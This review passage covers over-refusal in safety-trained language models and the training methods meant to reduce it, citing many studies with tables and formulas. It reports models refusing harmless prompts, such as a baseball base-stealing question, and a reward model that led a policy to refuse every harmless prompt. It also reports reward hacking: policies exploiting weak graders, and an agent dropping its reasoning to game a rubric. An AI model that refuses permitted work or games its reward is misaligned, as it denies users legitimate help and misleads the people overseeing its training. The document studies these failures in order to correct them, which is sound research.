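Lu and colleagues measured $K$ on 25 harmful, 25 boundary and 25 ordinary prompts. By this measure, harmful and boundary prompts were very similar and remained so throughout fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the similarity comes from pretraining and lets the effect of refusal training spread from harmful prompts to boundary prompts. Ordinary prompts were also affected. The probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% during training, although the model's general ability held up.

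Their remedy, contrastive refinement, is an extra training stage before the supervised pass. It uses 250 safe XSTest prompts and 500 harmful ones, without responses. The loss, applied at a middle layer, pulls the model's internal representations of safe prompts together, does the same for harmful prompts, and pushes the two groups apart. The later layers stay frozen. They then ran the same supervised pass as in their repeat of Bianchi and colleagues' experiment. For comparison, they also added the 250 XSTest prompts, with answers, directly to the supervised data.

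| Model and method | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe on harmful prompts | Preferred to the plain pass | OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain pass | 72% | 72% | – | 41% |
| with answered XSTest prompts | 69% | 77% | 50.1% | 41% |
| with contrastive refinement | 83% | 81% | 51.8% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain pass | 34% | 95% | – | 47% |
| with answered XSTest prompts | 53% | 95% | 49.9% | 47% |
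| with contrastive refinement | 71% | 94% | 45.8% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain pass | 59% | 93% | – | 45% |
| with answered XSTest prompts | 59% | 91% | 49.7% | 45% |
| with contrastive refinement | 85% | 91% | 46.0% | 39% |

Contrastive refinement lowered safety by no more than two points, and it made the smallest model safer. General quality suffered more. A model judge rated the plain version's responses higher for both larger models, and accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell by three to six points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does nothing to protect the model's existing knowledge.

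### Adjusting activations after training

A developer who already has an over-cautious model may not want to repeat its safety training. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) repair such a model by adjusting its activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt. They average the activations at one layer over 64 harmful prompts and subtract the average over 64 harmless ones. The difference, $R$, is the direction activations move when the model is likely to refuse.

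Training then gives each prompt $q$ a target for its activation $a_q$. For harmless and boundary prompts the target is

$$a_q - s\,\frac{R\cdot a_q}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R$$

where $s$ is a constant. The fraction measures how far the activation already points towards refusal, so a prompt that the model is strongly inclined to refuse gets a larger correction. Harmful prompts get a plus sign in place of the minus. When the researchers tried moving every prompt by the same amount, the model began to produce nonsense.

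The method changes a single layer and needs prompts but no written responses. It took four minutes on one GPU, compared with 15 for supervised fine-tuning. Across five over-refusal sets, the average share of prompts that Llama 2 7B Chat answered rose from 62% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 81%. The share of harmful AdvBench requests that the model refused fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. Gemma 7B gained much less, from 72% to 77%, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. The safety tests used only plain requests, so they don't show whether the repaired models are easier to jailbreak.

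Changing activations or token choices while the model is running can also reduce over-refusal without retraining, but it often removes correct refusals too. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on Qwen2.5-3B. One cut refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts from 26% to 9%, but it also cut refusals of harmful HarmBench requests from 68% to 51%. Deleting the refusal direction brought both rates to zero. The paper's own system, which checks the model's first response before deciding whether to replace it, raised HarmBench refusals to 90% but barely changed over-refusal, which fell to 24% on OR-Bench and rose from 12% to 15% on XSTest.

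### The repairs on equal data

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods using the same kind of training data. The researchers' own set had 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 boundary prompts with answers. They asked why a model trained on such a set still over-refuses when every label is correct.

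The proposed explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the model's parameters. Refusals resemble one another, so the harmful examples push in a few shared directions and their effects add up. Answers to boundary prompts vary, and their gradients are more scattered. On boundary prompts, the combined push from the harmful examples was closer to the gradient for refusing than to the gradient for answering.

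Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the updates for boundary prompts:

$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for answering a boundary prompt, and the columns of $V$ are the ten directions. GOAL also includes a contrastive loss like Lu and colleagues'. GOAL leaves the updates from harmful examples unchanged, because weakening them could make the model less safe. Those updates therefore still push the model towards refusal, but learning to answer boundary prompts no longer moves the parameters along those ten directions.

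These results are for Llama 2 7B Chat. None of the training prompts came from CoCoNot or OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Method | OR-Bench hard subset answered | CoCoNot answered | OKTest answered | Safe on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26% | 72% | 76% | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66% | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| Contrastive refinement | 73% | 86% | 92% | 94% |
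| Activation repair | 75% | 85% | 93% | 95% |
| GOAL | 77% | 90% | 97% | 96% |

Ordinary fine-tuning with 100 answered boundary prompts achieved most of the improvement. Contrastive refinement and activation repair did better on OR-Bench, which had supplied some of the training prompts, but had no clear advantage on the two unfamiliar sets. On those sets, ordinary fine-tuning beat both methods with Llama 2 13B but did worse with Gemma 7B. GOAL was the best or close to it throughout, but its designers ran the comparison. Developers would do well to try answered boundary prompts first and adopt a more complicated method only if it does better on prompts from a new source.

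### Where the explanations disagree

In Kim and Kim's experiment, removing one stock sentence from the refusals raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 39% to 71%. The requests alone can't easily explain this change, because the harmful requests, their harmless wording and their similarity to boundary prompts before training were the same in every version. Chen and colleagues' account is more compatible with the result, because repetitive refusals would make the harmful examples push the model in the same directions. But Llama still failed to answer 29% of the safe prompts, so the stock sentence can't be the only cause.

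The accounts also differ on how much answered examples can achieve. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, adding 250 of them did not improve OR-Bench results on two of the three models, which suggests that the similarity between the prompts has to be reduced first. Xue and colleagues' findings suggest that the examples may instead have failed because they came from XSTest and didn't match the harmful training requests. López-Ávila and colleagues' results with matched pairs favour this second explanation, although they used far more examples and a different model.

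Researchers also disagree about whether a model already represents harmful and boundary prompts differently. Chen and colleagues saw the two groups separate at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, with more overlap in later layers. Dabas and colleagues found a flat boundary that perfectly separated the prompts a model refused from those it answered. Lu and colleagues, working with newer pretrained models, found that classifiers using the models' internal features weren't accurate enough to rely on. The results may differ because Llama 2 7B Chat had already been through safety training. If so, a light adjustment may be enough for a finished chat model, while a pretrained model may first have to learn the distinction.

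## Adding a rule-based safety term to the reward

Mu and colleagues put the refusal policy into the reward, whereas a supervised pass conveys it only through the responses somebody wrote. Their method, rule-based rewards, breaks the instructions a company would give its annotators into short statements about a response. A language model judges whether each statement is true, and a formula turns the judgements into a score. During PPO, the researchers add this score to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

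### Propositions, features and classes

Mu and colleagues wrote 21 of these statements, which they call propositions. Examples are that the response apologises briefly, that it criticises the user, and that it contains disallowed content. The researchers kept the propositions narrow because language models judge a single fact more accurately than they apply a long policy.

Whether a proposition counts for or against a response depends on the type of response that the policy requires.

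| The response… | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| states an inability to comply | Required | Desired | In no class |
| judges the user | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | In no class |
| encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | In no class |
| answers the request in full | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |
| contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

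A grader model receives the prompt, the response, a description of the policy and a few worked examples, and is told to answer only yes or no. The method estimates how likely the proposition is to be true from the probabilities the grader assigns to "yes" and "no", not from the answer itself. The team used a grader trained only for helpfulness, which labelled disallowed content more precisely. A grader with refusal training might also decline the task, as Llama 3 8B often did when Xie and colleagues tried it as a judge.

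The method then calculates the probability that a response belongs to each of five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. It multiplies the probabilities of the propositions relevant to each class, then rescales the results so that the five probabilities add up to one. Suppose that an ideal hard refusal needed only an apology, a statement of inability and no extra content, and that the grader gave these probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.90. Their product is about 0.84 before rescaling.

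The method calculates the safety score from features, which are the probabilities of the propositions and classes. It uses 20 features for a hard refusal, 23 for a soft refusal and 18 for a prompt that the model should answer.

### The formula and its weights

The total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from the helpfulness reward model, $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The sum is the rule-based reward.

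To fit the weights, the team needed responses whose correct ranking they already knew. They had a model without safety training write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a flat refusal, the model might write one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, such as a judgemental tone, and one response with the harmful content. Automatic filters checked that each response had the intended traits. The policy then determined the ranking, so nobody had to compare the responses by hand.

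The weights minimise a hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_a,y_b)\in\mathcal{D}}\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

In each pair from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y_a$ is the response that should rank higher. A pair adds nothing to the loss if $y_a$ scores at least one point higher than $y_b$. Otherwise, it adds the amount by which $y_a$ falls short of that one-point lead. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a standard laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

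The method needed 518 responses labelled by hand: 268 for prompts to answer, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. The researchers marked which propositions were true of each response, then reworded the grader's instructions until its answers matched their labels well. They could correct a badly worded instruction for all the data at once, whereas a mistake in the instructions given to human annotators may mean collecting the data again.

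The laptop fit is only a small part of the computation. During PPO, a grader comparable in size to GPT-4 must judge 13 to 18 propositions for every response to a safety prompt.

Developers can also test the total reward before reinforcement learning by counting how often it ranks a worse response above the ideal one on held-out prompts. On requests that called for a hard refusal, the helpfulness model alone did not separate ideal refusals, poor refusals and harmful answers, but adding the rules put them in the right order.

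### How large the weights should be

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, using only the five classes. An ideal response earned 1 point, and a response with flaws in style earned ⅓ of a point. Unacceptable and illogical responses each lost ⅓ of a point, and a disallowed response lost 1 point.

Suppose that the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2.5 and a good refusal 0.1, and that the grader is certain of both classes.

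| | Harmful answer | Good refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Total with the hand-set weights | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Total with the weights multiplied by ten | −7.5 | 10.1 |

With the original weights, the harmful answer still scores higher than the refusal, so PPO would make the harmful answer more likely. Multiplying the weights by ten puts the refusal 17.6 points ahead.

A much smaller increase would have been enough. The two responses tie when the multiplier is 1.2, and the refusal leads by one point at 1.7. The hinge loss for this pair is 1.4 with the original weights and reaches zero at 1.7, so raising the weights further would not reduce it. The team also used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during fitting. OpenAI describes the aim as enforcing the safety preferences without changing the total reward more than necessary.

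If the weights are too large, the helpfulness score has little effect on the total reward. Suppose one answer to a harmless question is excellent but mentions the safety policy, which counts as a style flaw, and another is dull but has no such flaw. With the larger weights, the dull answer leads by 6.7 points before the helpfulness score is added. Large weights also weaken the KL penalty's restraint, because the effect of a reward lead depends on its size relative to $\beta$.

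### Hand-set and fitted weights in training

Mu and colleagues compared the two kinds of weights on a medium-sized model, trained with about 0.5% of the compute used for their largest. In the paper's results table, the headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped in most rows, so the columns below follow the paper's text. "Ideal style" means the model refused a harmful request exactly as the policy specified.

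| Reward in PPO | Safe responses | Harmless prompts not refused | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| With hand-set rule weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| With hand-set weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| With fitted rule weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

Even the smaller hand-set weights made the model safe, so the helpfulness model probably didn't often give harmful answers as large an advantage as in the invented example. But these weights had almost no effect on refusal style, because a perfect refusal scored only two-thirds of a point more than a flawed one, and the helpfulness score could easily outweigh that.

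Multiplying the weights by ten improved both safety and style, but the model then refused 12.3% of harmless prompts, about twice the 6.3% with fitted weights. The fitted weights gave the best balance but not the safest model, so a developer who worries mainly about harmful answers could reasonably choose the larger hand-set weights.

The hand-set weights may have caused more over-refusal because they apply only to classes. According to the table of propositions, a statement of inability to comply belongs to no class when the prompt is harmless. The fitted version includes that statement as a separate feature, so fitting can give refusals a direct penalty.

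### The large model against human safety data

For their main comparison, Mu and colleagues trained three large models. The first used only helpfulness data. The second added human ratings of responses to the safety prompts, used as demonstrations and to train the reward model. The third used the rule-based reward with fitted weights, after supervised training that included the ideal responses written for fitting those weights.

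Researchers on the team then judged responses to 283 harmless prompts and 70 that called for a hard refusal, without knowing which model had written each response.

| Model | Safe, human judges | Not over-refusing, human judges | Safe, automatic test | Not over-refusing, automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 97.8% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
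| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

The rule-based model refused 3% of the harmless prompts, compared with 15% for the model trained on human safety data. One of these prompts was a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The model trained on human data apologised and declined, while the other two models answered.

The human-data model was still the safest. The safety figures understate its lead because they include responses to harmless prompts. If all the unsafe responses were to the 70 harmful prompts, the rule-based model responded unsafely to about one in seven of those prompts, and the helpfulness-only model to about one in three.

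The results are clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. By the team's own measure, 69.3% of the helpfulness-only model's responses were safe, compared with 96.0% of the rule-based model's and 99.8% of the human-data model's. The rule-based reward therefore prevented most of the unsafe responses, but the rule-based model still gave far more of them than the human-data model did (4.0% against 0.2%).

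Neither kind of safety training clearly reduced general ability.

| Benchmark | Helpfulness only | Human safety data | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.9% | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | 90.9% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 94.0% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.5% | 39.8% | 38.8% |

The rule-based model has the lowest scores on MMLU and Lambada. Its largest gaps, 1.5 points on MMLU and 1.9 on Lambada, are between one and two standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

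### The reward model that favoured every refusal

The human-data model in these comparisons was the team's second attempt. The first attempt, described earlier, refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set because its reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. That first model also got a perfect safety score, so a test for harmful answers alone would have ranked it first.

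The ratings were sound, but the examples included three good refusals for every bad one, so a reward model that ignored the prompt and favoured refusals would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

The reward model learned something close to that rule, and PPO then exploited it, because refusals are easy to produce and reliably scored well whatever the prompt said. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but the other 99% contained no unsafe requests and so did little to correct the mistake.

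The repair added a low-ranked refusal for every harmless prompt. Good and bad refusals were now about equal in number, so a reward model had to use the prompt to tell them apart rather than favour all refusals. The retrained model still refused 15% of harmless prompts, so balancing the examples solved only part of the problem.

Mu and colleagues argue that this kind of failure comes from turning instructions into comparisons and training a reward model on those comparisons. The reward model may lose distinctions that were clear in the instructions. A rule-based reward skips that step and directly penalises refusals of harmless prompts. But it depends on the prompt being labelled correctly. If an automatic label wrongly calls a request harmful, the reward penalises answering it instead of refusing it.

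The rules can also correct a biased reward model. The team showed this on the medium-sized model, with the repaired human data and with safety data from an outdated policy.

| Reward model | Safe responses | Harmless prompts not refused | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human safety data, plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Outdated safety data | 96.8% | 80.1% | 0% |
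| Outdated safety data, plus rules | 97.9% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| Only 518 human-rated responses | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% |

Adding rules to the human-data reward model cut wrong refusals from 25% to 8% but lowered safety by three points. Adding them to the reward model trained on outdated data improved both measures. A company that changes its policy can add rules to an old reward model and may not need to relabel everything. In the last row, the human-data method was limited to as many labelled responses as the rule-based one, and it refused even more harmless prompts. Different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is approximate.

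### How large the grader has to be

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes. A ranking error means that the total reward put a worse response above the ideal one.

| Grader | Compute relative to the largest | Propositions judged correctly | Errors, hard refusal | Errors, soft refusal | Errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 44% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
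| Medium | 0.5% | 75% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 94% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Smaller graders made most of their mistakes on harmless prompts, and so did the models trained with them. Safety stayed about constant across grader sizes, but over-refusal fell as the grader got larger. Refusal style was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest. The team suggests that the smallest grader mainly encouraged refusal, so the model learned to refuse well, while the middle graders discouraged needless refusals but could not recognise good style.

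A developer who saves money on the grader will therefore pay for it mainly in over-refusal, which a test for harmful answers won't detect.

Average accuracy can also be misleading. The extra-small grader judged disallowed content correctly 7.4% of the time, and the small grader 92.5%. For statements of inability to comply, the figures were 5.6% and 94.4%. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 100%, as it would if one grader nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always no. The small grader's 92.5% may mean only that few of the labelled responses contained disallowed content. Measuring accuracy separately on responses for which a proposition is true and on those for which it is false would expose this problem.

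Such a grader may still be somewhat useful, because the features are probabilities. If a harmful answer raises the probability of "yes" from 2% to 20%, the grader's answer stays the same but the reward can change. This may be why the small grader produced so few ranking errors on hard refusals.

Some propositions were difficult even for the largest grader. It was least accurate, at 83%, in judging whether a response fully answered the request, which is a matter of degree.

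### Objections

The automatic evaluation reused the propositions from training. If the grader misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as safe, the model may learn to produce such answers, and the same grader will miss them in the test. The team tested on different prompts and replaced the fitted weights with yes-or-no thresholds, but neither change removes grader errors common to training and testing.

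The other tests suggest that the problem did not determine the result. The human judges rated the rule-based model safer than the automatic test did. On the WildChat prompts, Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier, rated 95.2% of the rule-based model's responses safe, close to the team's own 96.0%, and ranked the three models in the same order. But the human judges belonged to the team that designed the method, and they saw only 70 prompts that called for a refusal.

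Work in other fields gives more reason for caution. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a grader that checked each response against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, but it stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

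About a third of the wrong marks went to responses that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, which supports Mu and colleagues' decision to put one fact in each proposition. Even with the stronger grader, training made responses more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness. Judges who used the criteria preferred the model trained with that grader, while judges who saw only the responses preferred the original model.

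Developers can watch for this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 steps on unfamiliar prompts, once with the training grader and once with a stronger judge from a different model family. A growing gap between the two scores is a sign that the model is learning to exploit the training grader, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

Another objection is that rules suit only behaviour that people can describe clearly. A grader can easily check for an apology, but the quality of an essay is much harder to express as propositions. Mu and colleagues accept this and leave qualities of that kind to the helpfulness model. The limit also applies to refusals, since soft refusals had poor style under the default settings and the team had to change the mix of training prompts to improve them.

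The method also reduces human oversight. People label 518 responses and a model makes every later judgement, so any bias in the grader can spread through the whole run. OpenAI acknowledges the risk and recommends combining rules with human feedback. However, the human-data method involved people more and still produced a reward model with a serious fault that nobody noticed until PPO had finished. With about 20 named weights, reviewers can at least see what raises or lowers the reward. They still need to read samples of the responses, because the weights don't show whether the grader is judging a proposition incorrectly.

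### Safety rubrics in 2025 and 2026

Later projects extended the idea to longer lists of criteria, usually called rubrics. In *QA-LIGN* (2025), a language model turns written principles into a checklist of questions about each response. Developers can change the weight of a principle without retraining a reward model. The method reduced both successful attacks and false refusals.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items. They kept 89 that varied enough in their experiments and fitted a linear reward to rankings made by three open models. When they raised the weight on helpfulness, all three models became more helpful but also more harmful. A visible weight lets a developer choose the balance between helpfulness and harm but doesn't remove the trade-off.

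For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the rankings favoured sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. The fitted weight on sycophancy was therefore positive, but the team could see this before training and change it to a penalty. Mu and colleagues' weights are less likely to pick up such a preference, because their rankings came from the policy rather than a model's opinions. Gaebler and colleagues trained by supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring response from a fixed set, so their results don't show how the reward would hold up under reinforcement learning.

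For agents, a rubric can cover actions as well as words. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored an agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gave them, the safety of its final response and its helpfulness. Programs checked every criterion except refusal, which needed a model judge, so the agent had fewer chances to exploit a grader's mistakes. The team compared this rubric with two simpler rewards in GRPO. One was a coarse rule that rewarded refusing harmful requests without using any tool, and the other was a safety classifier's verdict.

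| Reward | Qwen3-8B: average risk | Qwen3-8B: tool-use score | Qwen3-14B: average risk | Qwen3-14B: tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 52.7% | 83.7 | 54.8% | 85.3 |
| Coarse rule | 24.2% | 80.8 | 26.4% | 81.2 |
| Safety classifier | 26.0% | 79.2 | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| Four-part rubric | 15.9% | 79.5 | 24.8% | 82.5 |

The rubric clearly helped the smaller model, but on the larger one it beat the coarse rule by less than two points. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, both simpler rewards led to repetitive text or a failure to use tools at all. The rubric avoided both problems and lowered the average risk from 37.1% to 28.2%.

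Loye and colleagues also compared fixed weights for the four parts with weights a language model chose for each task. The results differed by no more than three points, and the fixed weights did slightly better overall. Removing the helpfulness part lowered the tool-use score by 2.1 points and made the agent slightly safer, while removing the response-safety part lowered safety by 12 points. The agent could also game the reward by leaving out its reasoning, so the team added a 0.6 penalty for this.

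Some newer rewards score harmless prompts separately. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a safe response to a harmful prompt 1.5 points. On a sensitive prompt that the model should answer, a safe response earns only 0.5 points and answering earns the other point, so a model that refuses everything loses most of the reward on these prompts. *SAVeR²* (2026), which is for reasoning models, also rewards the reasoning. On harmless prompts, the model earns points for considering safety, concluding that the request isn't malicious, and then working on the task.

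Most of these rewards still add up separate scores, as Mu and colleagues' formula does, so a response can make up for a serious fault by earning points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this in medical consultations. Training raised the rubric score, but two judges who saw the answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "criterion bleeding" for satisfying one criterion at the expense of another, for instance by using stock refusal phrases to earn safety points. Loye and colleagues limit the problem within each part of their rubric by giving the whole part a penalty score if the agent breaks a strict criterion, whatever else it did well.

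*AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that revises rubrics during training and keeps a record of earlier changes. In one example, a model could refuse harmless questions about medicines and still earn points for avoiding dosing changes, recommending a consultation and using cautious language. An earlier revision had penalised all refusals, which reduced generic refusals but later led to overly direct answers to dangerous dosing questions. The new revision lowered the reward for standard cautions and added points for ordinary guidance that included when to seek help. It penalised a refusal only if the question was clearly harmless and the response offered neither a next step nor a medical reason for declining.

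## Balancing safety and helpfulness in one reward

Researchers have tried several alternatives to adding a safety score to a helpfulness score. They have multiplied the two scores, used different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, set a limit on harm, and scored a model's reasoning separately from its answer.

### Multiplying compared with adding

Suppose a model gives three responses to a request for dangerous technical details, and each response gets one score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety.

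| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Limited safe answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Full harmful answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reinforcement learning depends on the differences between rewards, which are the same under both rules here because each sum is exactly 1 more than the product. The limited answer leads the bare refusal by 0.6 either way. The product looks much harsher on refusals because the bare refusal earns only 14% of the best available reward under it, compared with 65% under the sum. If the three responses formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be −0.54, +1.40 and −0.86 under either rule.

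For helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, the two rules are related by

$$hs = (h+s) - 1 + (1-h)(1-s)$$

The last term is zero whenever a response is perfectly safe or perfectly helpful, which is true of all three responses in the table. The rules differ only on responses that fall short on both. A vague harmful answer with a helpfulness of 0.4 and a safety of 0 has a product of 0 and a sum of 0.4. If every response in a group is harmful, the sum gives the most detailed one the highest reward, while the product gives them all zero, so the model isn't trained towards any of them.

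The product is also less sensitive to scale. Doubling the helpfulness scores changes the sums to 1.2, 2.4 and 2, so the harmful answer now beats the refusal. The products also double, but their order stays the same. But a refusal with a helpfulness of exactly 0 would earn no more than a harmful answer, so a product reward works only if refusals get a helpfulness score above 0.

Neither rule can reward a limited safe answer that the model never writes. In a group of four refusals and four harmful answers, each refusal gets an advantage of +1, so training makes refusals more likely. The supervised pass therefore has to show the model examples of limited safe answers first.

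### Safe completions

Yuan and colleagues used a product reward for safe completions, the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. Two reward models score each final answer, and training uses

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting useful alternatives. This rewards the model for writing a better refusal when it can't safely answer.

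The method builds on an earlier one that OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give a model safety prompts together with the relevant parts of the written policy, and record its reasoning and answers.
3. Filter these examples with a reward model that can read the policy.
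4. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the helpful model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
5. Run reinforcement learning, with the same reward model providing a safety reward.

Earlier methods used the policy only to label training data, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules directly and needs no answers written by people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace, for use on a pornographic website. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 balanced resisting StrongREJECT jailbreaks with answering safe XSTest prompts better than GPT-4o and other leading models did. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison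 doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

In deliberative alignment, the demonstrations teach the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues replaced that choice with three response modes:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers a harmless request in full.
- **Safe completion:** it gives general guidance without operational details when the policy restricts a subject but doesn't rule it out.
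- **Refusal with redirection:** it declines, briefly explains why and offers alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

o3 had answered the firework question in full, whereas GPT-5 declined to specify currents or batteries but offered to write a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers.

### How safe completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two models similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. In the other, they compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training.

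The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A judge model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A flat refusal scored 1, safety advice 2, a partial answer or useful alternative 3, and a full answer 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe completions made the model safer on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

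The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts may not reflect less over-refusal, because a model can raise its score from 1 to 3 by adding a useful alternative to a refusal, without answering any more of the request. That may be better for the user. Benign prompts are a better test of over-refusal, and the gain there was small.

People also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

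| | Refusal-trained model | Safe-completion model | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Reviewers also rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe in the controlled comparison and half as many in the production one. When they weighed safety and helpfulness together, they were much more likely to prefer the safe-completion models.

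The models' remaining mistakes were also less serious. Another model judge rated the unsafe answers for the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. On 620 prompts about biological risks, it rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one and roughly half a point more helpful.

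One would expect milder mistakes from a safety score that falls as violations become more severe. But Yuan and colleagues changed the demonstrations as well as the reward, and they don't report a version that added the scores instead of multiplying them. Their results support the method as a whole but don't show how much that choice contributed.

### A different reward for each type of prompt

Another option is to stop asking one formula to handle every prompt. Kim and colleagues did this in TARS, a method for training reasoning models. It uses a safety reward on harmful prompts and a task reward on harmless ones:

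$$r_{\text{total}} = r_f\cdot\begin{cases} r_s & \text{for harmful prompts}\\ r_n & \text{for harmless prompts}\end{cases}
\qquad
r_s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_i s_i<0.1\\ 1-\max_i s_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_i$ is the answer's harm score in category $i$, such as violence or hate, from OpenAI's moderation tool. An answer whose highest score is 0.05 earns the full reward of 1, while one whose highest score is 0.4 earns 0.6. For harmless prompts, $r_n$ is the score from a general preference reward model, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The format reward $r_f$ is 1 if the model correctly separates its reasoning from its answer and 0 otherwise.

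On a harmful prompt, TARS gives the maximum reward to both a bare refusal and a limited safe answer. Unlike the product reward, it therefore gives the model no incentive to prefer the limited answer. Only the rewards on harmless prompts discourage refusing.

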